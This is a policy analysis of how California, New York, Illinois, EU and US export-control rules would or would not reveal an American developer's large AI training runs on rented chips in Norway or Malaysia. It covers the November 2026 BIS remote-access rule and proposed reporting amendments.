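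The outcome matters for training abroad mainly because of models that developers never release. If Congress overrode California's requirement for internal-use summaries without replacing it, no American government would receive regular reports about such models. Trahan's version might improve on California's, since Lau and colleagues report that it would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models.

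### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. The preamble says a developer must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, no matter where it trained the model. It therefore makes no difference whether the Delaware developer rented its chips in Norway, Virginia or Malaysia.

The basic duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation, including the number of training operations and the training time, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The developer must also publish a summary of its training data.

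The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. They must test the models, report serious incidents and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure, which would include the Norwegian building.

The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days at 35 percent of peak speed would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to pass the EU threshold but not California's. The run would pass the EU threshold on about day 33.

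The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. According to the preamble, developers can know before training ends that they will meet the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance. The Commission could therefore learn of a training run in Norway while it was still under way.

But the Act regulates developers that put models on the market. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so a developer that never intended to sell its model in Europe would have nothing to notify. Building the model into a product sold there would normally count as putting it on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

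### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). They also committed to having an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and a board committee oversee it all.

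The commitment to monitor training should apply equally to OpenAI's runs in Malaysia and Texas. But the findings go to the company's board, and the four commitments do not include telling the government about a run. Microsoft, which plans to rent the Narvik chips, did not sign. Arnold & Porter notes that a signatory that broke a commitment could face a claim for deceptive practices or, if it is publicly traded, for misleading investors.

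Under a separate voluntary scheme, the government can vet advanced models for up to a month before their public release, so this scheme also depends on a release. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump set it up by executive order.

The table assumes an American developer that trains a model of more than 10^26 operations on a Norwegian company's cluster.

| Law or commitment | What brings the developer in | What it must report or publish | Earliest notice of a particular model |
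|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Starting or completing the training; over $500 million revenue for most duties | Risk framework, release reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Internal-use summary, or release |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same, plus a company disclosure statement | Internal-use summary, or release |
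| Illinois SB 315 | Being a frontier developer; over $500 million revenue for audits | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Internal-use summary, or release |
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the EU market | Notice of passing 10^25 operations, documentation on request, incidents | Before or during training |
| White House Accord | Signing it | Nothing to the government | None |

### What a report from the cloud company would add

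If the Norwegian company had to file, for any customer, the report that BIS proposed for American providers, it would have 15 days to report the size and dates of the training run.

That report would cover a model never used outside the company. If the Delaware developer trained a model in Norway, found it disappointing and deleted it, California would probably never learn of it, because the developer would have released nothing and would have no internal use to assess. The provider would still have had to report the run if it knew about it.

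A developer might also keep a very large model in-house and use it to train a smaller one for sale, which is called distillation. New York's legislators dropped distilled models from the final RAISE Act, as MultiState notes. The smaller model could then fall below the threshold, and the developer would not have to file a release report. A large developer would still have to send California a summary of any risk assessment it made of using the original model internally, but the summary need not include the date or size of the training run.

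None of these laws requires developers to disclose where they trained a model. California's release report includes the model's release date but not when or where the developer trained it, and the EU's required documentation does not list a location. BIS's proposed form for cloud providers also left out the data centre's address, which BIS could have requested because a provider always knows which building it rented out.

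The provider could also check the developer's figures. Suppose the developer rented 100,000 chips for 60 days and told the EU that its model took 8 × 10^25 operations. The Norwegian company's billing records would show enough machine time for up to

10^5 × 10^15 × 5.2 × 10^6 = 5.2 × 10^26 operations,

or about 1.8 × 10^26 at 35 percent of peak speed. An official could then ask what the remaining machine time was for. The developer might truthfully answer that it ran hundreds of small experiments, and the provider could not contradict it.

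The state laws include some independent checks. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but a technician at the Norwegian data centre works for a different company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audits with laws that rely on documents developers write themselves. An auditor could find an invoice from the Norwegian data centre, but it will check whether the developer complied with its safety duties rather than count training runs.

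Developers' reports are better on almost everything else, since the Norwegian company would know little about the model or about training on other clouds. To learn both what a model can do and whether the developer had declared all its training runs, a government would need reports from both companies.

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have regulated both developers and cloud companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to train one. SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces back to SB 1047, has no such requirement for cloud companies. A Norwegian cloud company with no business in California could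 probably have ignored SB 1047 anyway.

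## How chip export conditions make foreign data centres screen customers

A Norwegian cloud company would find it harder to ignore BIS than California, because it probably uses Nvidia chips, whose export BIS controls. In November 2026 BIS began requiring chip suppliers to find out who rents computing power from the foreign data centres they supply. A data centre has to question all its customers to identify the Chinese-owned ones, so American developers have to answer too, but the data centre doesn't have to tell BIS what those developers are training.

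### How American law follows a chip abroad

BIS's export regulations still apply to an American chip after its sale, and the "foreign direct product rule" extends them to many chips made abroad with American technology. A Norwegian company that sends such a chip to Malaysia is re-exporting it. If the company gives the chip to a new user in Norway, or puts it to a new use there, it may be making an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence from BIS, even if no American takes part.

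BIS can require a licence because of the country a chip is going to, the company that will receive it, or what that company will do with it. It can attach conditions to the licence, or exempt a shipment as long as somebody files a report. Suppliers do much of the enforcement. A server maker breaks American law if it ships chips knowing that they will be put to a forbidden use, so it has good reason to question the buyer first.

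BIS can order suppliers to stop selling chips to a Norwegian company. Losing next year's chips would worry a company with no American assets, even if an American fine may not worry it much. The 2024 cloud proposal did not give BIS this power over an independent Norwegian provider.

### From cloud services to remote access

In advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, BIS said that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent time on a machine in Singapore that it could not lawfully buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this guidance widely cited.

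BIS tightened the rules for buyers in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November and introduced the headquarters test for chips. Suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere if the chips were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The text didn't mention renting, and BIS asked the public at the time how it should deal with Chinese companies that rented computing power.

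Many Chinese companies apparently rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China. According to the article, smugglers may also have sent some of those chips on to China.

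In January 2025, BIS published Biden's last and much broader attempt, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models. It exempted most shipments to 18 close partners, including Norway. Elsewhere, a customer could receive about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence.

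Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated data-centre operators. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, the conditions included a credible plan for physical, cyber and personnel security, or a record of meeting such standards, and no ties to certain military and intelligence users. Validation would have given BIS a continuing relationship with the operator, unlike a licence for a single shipment.

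Under Trump, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Instead, it issued guidance warning suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. It also told exporters to check data centres above 10 megawatts more carefully. A data centre of that size could hold roughly 4,000 chips at the ratio of chips to power in the original Narvik plan. The guidance largely did not restrict ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies.

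BIS attached an explicit customer-screening duty to chip licences in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China, but capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold to American customers for use in the United States. The Federal Register text requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" checks to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must verify the buyer's restrictions on remote access and on transfers of model weights.

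These conditions applied only to buyers that needed such a licence. A Malaysian data centre that bought chips without one and rented them to a company in Shanghai had no comparable duty.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule that closed this gap was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because Trump ordered agencies to change the term.

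BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Its main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies headquartered in the restricted countries. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, as well as Macau.

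#### How much computing power triggers the rule

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the doubled speed and the halved length cancel out. The measure therefore avoids the ambiguity over number formats in the 2024 developer-reporting proposal.

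"Aggregate" TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Newer chips reach it sooner. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough, or four full racks of them.

The 12,000,000 TPP threshold is very low compared with those for large training runs. It equals 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of the cluster speed in the 2024 developer-reporting proposal. At 35 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations.

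TPP measures speed, so on a literal reading a Chinese company that rents 758 chips for a weekend counts as much as one that rents them for three years. The rule also doesn't make clear whether a data centre with ten Chinese customers, each renting 200 chips, has to add their chips together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

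BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's chips between them. Data centers are linked if physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

#### Parents, clients and missing answers

BIS interpreted "to or for" a restricted company broadly. According to the preamble, the licence requirement covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. That customer could be an American developer.

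Suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking how a data centre checks its customers. Under Note 3 to the new section, they are expected to obtain this information and be ready to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses, or can't provide enough, the supplier is presumed to have "knowledge" of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The 2024 cloud proposal gave providers much less reason to ask about training runs.

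The checks also cover more ownership than the licence requirement does, because the data centre must ask about stakes held by owners in the restricted countries as well as about headquarters. BIS set no minimum percentage, so if a fund in Shanghai owned 3 percent of an American developer, the data centre would probably have to record that, though the stake alone wouldn't make a licence necessary.

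#### Chips that are already installed

A data centre might lawfully buy chips for local banks and later rent them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats that change of use as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. The data centre then needs its own licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers about this requirement, and Katten says the warning must be in writing.

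Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS didn't define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12 million TPP (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

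The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, if the supplier files details with BIS. For example, Nscale has a site for ByteDance in Glomfjord, Norway. ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, so Nscale would need a licence to provide it with more than 758 H100s or their equivalent for training chatbots, but might not need one if ByteDance used the chips only to recommend TikTok videos. However, Katten points to a statement in the preamble that operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a licence, and advises companies to check before relying on the exemption.

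National Law Review notes that the chip rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company can therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required an American provider to identify that customer, so the chip rule doesn't fully replace the proposal, even for foreign customers.

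#### The licence for five countries

Separately, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It says these countries present a higher than normal risk that someone will divert chips to prohibited users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this licence. In exchange, the supplier must report its shipments by the first business day of the next month, according to National Law Review. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance, the number shipped and the date.

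BIS has therefore accepted that a shipment to an American company abroad may be worth reporting, but it asks about the chips, not the models the company trains on them.

### An American developer renting 100,000 chips in Malaysia

The Delaware developer now signs a three-year lease for 100,000 H100s in Malaysia. A Malaysian company will buy the chips, run the data centre and rent all the chips to the developer. The cluster has about 1.58 billion TPP, or 132 times the threshold in section 744.24.

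Before shipping the chips, the supplier has to decide whether it needs the Malaysian licence. The exclusion applies if the "ultimate consignee or end user" is headquartered in the United States. The Malaysian company is the consignee because it receives the chips, but the developer might be the end user. BIS's regulations define an end user as the person abroad that receives and ultimately uses an item, which doesn't fit a tenant who logs in from California. But the preamble to the new rule calls large renters "remote end users", so the Malaysian company could argue that the developer qualifies. A careful supplier would apply for a licence, and having an American tenant would presumably help the application.

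The supplier must also ask about the data centre's customer checks under section 744.24. The Malaysian company has to find out where the developer is headquartered and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls part of it. Katten advises data centres to get statements about how customers will use the chips, including for model training, and to write audit and termination rights into their contracts. If the Malaysian company takes that advice, it may have a signed statement that its American tenant is training a large model, but it has no duty to send that statement to BIS.

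Once the Malaysian company establishes that no restricted company will use the chips, section 744.24 doesn't require a licence. The American developer can use all 100,000 chips for a single run, and the rule doesn't require anyone to report it.

The lease could still cause legal problems if the developer sublets. If it rented 1,000 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, a licence would be required because those chips total about 15.8 million TPP. BIS could hold the Malaysian company responsible as well as the developer.

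The rule is harder to apply when a developer keeps all the chips but sells that Singapore subsidiary access to its finished model. The preamble covers providing models to a restricted company, but it is unclear how to measure the computing power involved. If only the chips that answer the subsidiary's requests count, the subsidiary would have to keep more than 757 H100s busy before the rule applied. If the whole cluster that trained the model counts, one modest contract could trigger the licence requirement. The second reading seems too harsh for BIS to have intended, but a cautious data centre operator might still ask the developer for a list of its corporate clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that the data centre's contracts with its customers, and those customers' own contracts, may both need amending.

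The results change if the developer buys the chips and installs them in a rented hall in Malaysia, or if it rents from a Norwegian company. The table covers only deals that involve no restricted company.

| Duty | Malaysian company owns the chips | Developer owns the chips, in Malaysia | Norwegian company owns the chips, in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to ship the chips | Probably | No | No |
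| Monthly report to BIS by the supplier | Only if the developer counts as the end user | Yes | No |
| Questions about who uses the computing power | Yes | Yes, about the developer's own customers | Yes |
| Report of the training run | No | No | No |

If the developer owns the chips in Malaysia, BIS learns which company has the cluster, how large it is and which country it is in. BIS would know much less about the Norwegian lease. It might find the developer's name in the supplier's files if it asked for them, but nobody would have to report the name unasked.

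An American cloud company running the Malaysian data centre would have to screen its customers in the same way. WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies operate. Ownership of the chips affects the five-country licence, however, which gives American companies an advantage over Malaysian ones.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS's power over chip suppliers is fairly secure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the government control exports of sensitive items for national security, and BIS has long blocked shipments of goods for particular uses. Barring Nvidia from sending chips to a data centre because of who will use them is a new but unsurprising use of that power.

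BIS's power to license the rental itself is less clear. It can rely on the Act's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country. Switching 1,000 chips from serving local banks to serving a Chinese developer fits that definition reasonably well. But a data centre that has served the same Chinese developer since 2024 hasn't changed its chips' end use. WilmerHale observes that BIS didn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS chose "future export restrictions" as the penalty for such data centres, which suggests that it may have been unsure it could punish them for continuing.

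BIS also says that some past rentals were already illegal. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets "for an entity" in the 2023 rule, in the preamble, as covering a Chinese company that is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of its computing power. If a small data centre with 1,000 H100s rented 510 of them to a Chinese company, the rental would total about 8 million TPP. That is below the new threshold but more than half the computing power, so on BIS's reading the supplier would have needed a licence under the older rule.

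The words "for an entity" can be read that way, but few companies would have done so. BIS had told cloud companies for years that providing computing power wasn't an export, and in 2023 it asked for comments on the rental problem without saying that its new rule covered any of it. In its May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test, BIS also said that bona fide data-centre operators need not stop using their chips "until further notice". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". A company that BIS tried to punish would have a good case that it had no fair warning.

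Companies can't easily challenge the rule in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the statute that people normally use to challenge regulations. A data centre could still claim that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether or violated the constitution, but it might have to wait until BIS penalised it or cut off its supplies.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle much of the argument by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the 2018 Act, alongside exports and transfers. BIS supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the extra power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

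The version the House passed in January 2026 covers remote access by a "foreign person", so BIS could in principle require a licence before a French developer rented chips in Norway. The Senate's bill would only let BIS control access by a "foreign person of concern", a narrower group linked to adversaries such as China.

Neither version would cover the Delaware developer when it rents in its own name. Its Irish subsidiary could fall under the House version, and BIS might then require a licence for the subsidiary's lease in Norway and ask about the training. The developer could avoid this by signing the lease itself.

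The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The remote-access rule gives them less reason to hurry unless a court rules against BIS, although some members might prefer a clear statute to a regulation that the next president can withdraw.

### Whether a licence could require reports on American customers

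BIS could try to get the missing information by adding a reporting requirement to a chip licence. The Malaysian company would receive its 100,000 chips on condition that it told BIS whenever any customer, American or foreign, used enough of them for a very large training run. None of the chip rules described above contains this condition.

A licence condition making foreign data centres report their very large American customers would probably be lawful if BIS tied it to a risk that the exported chips create. Licences often include reporting conditions, and the January 2026 rule already makes buyers screen remote users. BIS could argue that it needs to know about every very large customer because a Chinese group might rent through an American front company. It could also argue that an American model may be easier to steal from a foreign data centre. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows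 controls that protect national security and foreign policy and, unlike IEEPA, doesn't require a threat from abroad.

Congress said that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary for those purposes. A condition requiring the data centre to report the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates would be easy to defend. If it also required safety test results, which the data centre wouldn't have anyway, it would look like an indirect way to regulate American AI developers, especially since BIS never finished its own rule for them.

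The American developer would have few grounds to object, because it isn't the licence holder and the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment claim over their banks' records about them. More recent decisions have weakened that principle for some digital records, but hardly for records of the size of a company's lease. The Malaysian company could refuse the condition, but then it might not get the chips. European data-protection law would restrict what a provider in Norway could disclose about individuals, but a company's name and the size of its cluster are mostly not personal data.

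BIS would first have to find a licence to attach the condition to, and it has different openings in different places:

- In Malaysia and the other four countries, non-American buyers already need a licence, so BIS could add the condition now.
- American companies there are exempt as long as suppliers file monthly reports. BIS could amend the reporting rule to ask for the tenant's name and planned training runs, but the supplier may know neither.
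- A data centre that applies for a licence to serve Chinese companies could have to report all its large customers as part of the bargain.
- A Norwegian data centre with no restricted customers needs no licence at all, so BIS has nothing to attach the condition to.

Covering the Norwegian lease would therefore require a new regulation. BIS can add countries to the group of five, but it would struggle to argue that Norway poses an unusual risk of diversion. It could instead amend section 744.24 so that supplying a data centre that doesn't report very large training runs became a prohibited use in its own right. That would be a much larger step than adding a condition to a licence, and several allied governments would probably object to a worldwide licence requirement, as they did to the AI Diffusion Rule.

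BIS would also have to explain why an American developer should appear in a report when it trains in Norway but not when it trains in Virginia. BIS can't use export law to require a report on training in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States are not exports. One possible explanation for the difference is that BIS has inspectors and courts at home but not in Norway.

Trump may want to go further than reporting. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions his recent remarks about possible restrictions on American companies operating data centres abroad, but it isn't clear what policy, if any, will follow.

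### Installed chips and chips from elsewhere

BIS has the most influence just before chips ship. Once the Malaysian company has its 100,000 chips, BIS can't add a condition to a sale that needed no licence, and renting them to an American developer isn't a prohibited change of use. A new condition would therefore not cover clusters that companies bought earlier, unless BIS created another end-use control that applied to installed chips.

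The company still depends somewhat on its suppliers, because it will want spare parts, software updates and, within a few years, faster chips. BIS could refuse future licences to operators that didn't report on their existing clusters. This threat would work well against a growing company such as Firmus, which has promised customers far more capacity than it has built, but badly against the owner of a single cluster with a five-year tenant and no plans to expand.

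Data centres can't necessarily avoid US export rules by using foreign-made chips. National Law Review reports that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Most advanced chips depend on American design software or manufacturing equipment, so chips designed by a British company and made in a Taiwanese factory could still be subject to BIS's rules. A company can't avoid section 744.24 by building Nvidia chips into a foreign server either. The regulations normally ignore small amounts of American content in foreign products, but the new section removes that allowance if the seller knows about a prohibited use.

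A data centre equipped with Huawei chips would largely escape this pressure because it wouldn't need American suppliers. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could break American export rules, and that warning alone would deter an American developer from renting them. A Malaysian company with mostly Chinese customers might still buy them, particularly if each new Nvidia order came with more questions.

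Suppliers' incentives weaken the screening even where BIS has strong powers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a system in which suppliers must ask data centres whether their customers are restricted companies, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A supplier that wants the sale will be tempted to accept any plausible answer. BIS can demand the paperwork later, but it has few officers abroad to check it against what is happening in the data centre.

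## Amendments that would bring in domestic developers abroad

Commerce could also learn about American developers' foreign training runs by rewriting its 2024 proposals, without attaching any condition to a chip sale. It has four main choices:

- remove the US-person exclusion for customers above a threshold of computing power (the threshold amendment)
- make American developers report what they rent abroad (the purchase report)
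- treat the foreign subsidiaries of American clouds as American providers (the subsidiary amendment)
- forbid Americans to deal with non-US providers that don't identify their customers (the access condition)

BIS has not proposed any of these amendments. Only the purchase report and the access condition would cover the Delaware developer's lease from an independent Norwegian company.

### Academic proposals on American customers

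In October 2023, before BIS published the cloud proposal, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim recommended in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American providers identify customers, both American and foreign, whose use of computing power passed a threshold. The threshold could start at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, and providers would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of it.

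Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would report only those identified customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, and most of the suggested profiles involve sanctions lists or ties to countries of concern. An American developer would be most likely to match one by asking for far more computing power than the leading models of the day needed. A provider would report the Delaware company if it set out to train the largest model yet, but would probably only keep a file on it if it repeated last year's largest training run.

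After the cloud proposal appeared, Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that it might be appropriate for providers to identify American developers as well as foreign ones, because Americans could also develop dangerous models. The government could then check developers' own reports against their providers' records. To protect privacy, providers might report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect that a developer had broken a rule.

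Proposals since then have concentrated on Chinese users. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology to a proposal by Ramzanali, supports making cloud providers verify who uses their infrastructure and report it to federal authorities. Read literally, that would include Americans, but the main example is Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud until Reuters found evidence of it in Chinese procurement documents. The reply claims bipartisan support because the Trump and Biden administrations both proposed such checks. Those proposals covered only foreign customers, so the support might not extend to checks on Americans.

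### Removing the exclusion above a threshold

The threshold amendment would require BIS to add an exception to both versions of the exclusion in section 7.302(d), so that American customers would lose their exemption once their accounts passed a set amount of computing power. BIS would also have to replace "a foreign person" with "any person" in section 7.308(b). Otherwise, providers would identify large American customers but not report their training runs. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) opens with the question of whether the reader is a non-US citizen training powerful models on an American cloud, but under this amendment the reader's citizenship would no longer matter.

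American clouds would report the training runs to Commerce, and foreign resellers would report to their American suppliers. In the coverage table, the four rows for American developers that use an American cloud or its foreign reseller, in the United States or abroad, would change from "No" to "Yes" in both columns. Microsoft would have to report OpenAI's training at Narvik, but Firmus would not have to report OpenAI's training in Malaysia.

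Providers would need some way to pick out the customers they had to report. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, point out that ordinary billing already shows how much each customer uses. The cut-off still needs care. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. At the chip's 16-bit peak speed, the same assumptions give

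10^26 ÷ (0.34 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 38,000 chips,

so a provider that looked only for customers with 60,000 chips would miss some reportable runs.

Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing and comparing the answer with how the cluster behaves, to distinguish training from other work. In a big training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic outside the cluster. In one experiment, software trained on such measurements distinguished AI workloads of ten model types with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to the government.

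IEEPA would probably not support the amendment for a lease between two American companies in Virginia. The Defense Production Act is a better basis, as long as Congress keeps it in force, because BIS could use it to question a cloud company about its customers. Heim and colleagues doubted that the Act was enough because, in their view, it allows studies of industry but doesn't establish a continuing exchange of information or a way to verify the information. Congress would therefore probably have to legislate.

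Unlike the original proposal, the amendment would give developers a reason to rent from non-US providers, since doing so would let them avoid the amendment. They could also avoid it by buying their own chips, which is why Heim and colleagues wanted the duties to cover companies that supply computing power to themselves.

### Making developers report what they rent abroad

The purchase report would put the duty on the developer. BIS could add a third trigger to section 702.7 of its 2024 developer-reporting proposal, covering any US person that acquires the use of a large amount of computing power outside the United States. The developer would tell BIS the provider's name, the country, the number and model of the chips, the dates, and whether it planned a training run above 10^26 operations. The 2024 proposal would already have covered the run, but the new trigger would require the developer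 to report where the machines were. It would also settle the doubt about whether renting a cluster counts as possessing one.

#### The precedent of foreign bank accounts

Americans already file a similar report about their foreign financial accounts. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US person whose foreign accounts are together worth more than $10,000 at any time in a year must file a Report of Foreign Bank and Financial Accounts (FBAR) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The account holder files the report, and the foreign bank has no duties under this rule. The report is filed online as FinCEN Form 114 by 15 April, with an automatic extension to 15 October, and lists each bank's name and address, the account number and the highest balance in the year.

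Neither BIS nor the academic papers compare cloud leases with foreign bank accounts, so the parallel is only an analogy. But several of the FBAR's rules would work well for cloud leases.

The $10,000 threshold applies to the total across all of a person's foreign accounts, so splitting money among several banks does not avoid the reporting duty. An American who owns more than half of a foreign company must also report that company's foreign accounts. A purchase report with the same ownership rule would cover the Delaware developer's Irish subsidiary, which the 2024 proposal's definition of a covered US person left out.

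The FBAR also defines "foreign" by where the account is, so an account at an American bank's Paris branch is foreign and one at a French bank's New York branch is not. If BIS used the same test, OpenAI would have to report its use of Microsoft's machines at Narvik, and Anthropic would not have to report its lease from Nscale in West Virginia. This would change only the three rows of the coverage table in which an American developer uses a data centre abroad, whoever runs it. In each case the developer would file the training report, and nobody would have a new duty to identify customers.

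The penalties are much heavier than those for ignoring a BIS survey. An American who fails to file by mistake can owe up to $10,000, and a wilful violator can owe up to $100,000 or half the account balance, whichever is greater. Both dollar amounts rise with inflation. Wilful violators also risk a $250,000 fine and five years in prison, or more if they were breaking other laws too. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the government sought $2.72 million from a man who had failed to report 272 accounts on time over five years. The Supreme Court held that the penalty for a non-wilful violation applies per report, not per account, which cut the maximum to $50,000. BIS would want to specify whether leaving five leases off one form is one violation or five.

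For decades, many people didn't file. In 2002 the Treasury told Congress that perhaps a million taxpayers had to file and that fewer than 20 percent of them might be doing so. By 2015 filings had passed 1.1 million. Nobody knows exactly how many people should file, so the compliance rate is uncertain, but the increase is large. It came after the Swiss bank UBS agreed in 2009 to hand over the names of some American clients, and after a series of tax amnesties. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which presses foreign banks to report their American customers. Americans probably became more willing to report their accounts once they expected the banks to do it anyway.

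Developers would probably comply better than account holders did, because there are few of them and a company can't easily hide a lease worth hundreds of millions of dollars from its auditors and investors. The bigger risk is an incomplete report. For example, a developer might describe a training cluster as capacity for answering users' questions, and BIS would have nobody in Norway to ask how the cluster was being used.

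#### Setting the threshold for leases

Whether someone must file an FBAR depends on how much money is in the account, whatever the owner does with it. A purchase report could likewise depend on how many operations the rented chips could perform at peak speed, so that a developer couldn't avoid filing by arguing about what a training run is. If BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations in twelve months, renting about 3,200 H100s for a year would reach it. This threshold would also cover companies that only run finished models. A threshold of 3 × 10^26, or about 9,500 H100s for a year, would be more sensible, because chips running at 35 percent of peak need roughly that much capacity to perform 10^26 operations.

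Either limit would miss smaller runs that might still worry the government. Biden's AI order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A thousand H100s at 35 percent of peak could finish a run of that size in a little over three days. According to the Federal Register, BIS planned to cover those models in another survey. BIS would have to ask about biological models separately, regardless of the size of the lease.

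#### Legal basis and evasion

The Defense Production Act would support the purchase report, and IEEPA might too if BIS tied the report to the theft of models abroad. An act of Congress would be the safest basis. The FBAR is a precedent only for legislation, because it rests on a statute in which Congress told the Treasury to require Americans to report their foreign accounts.

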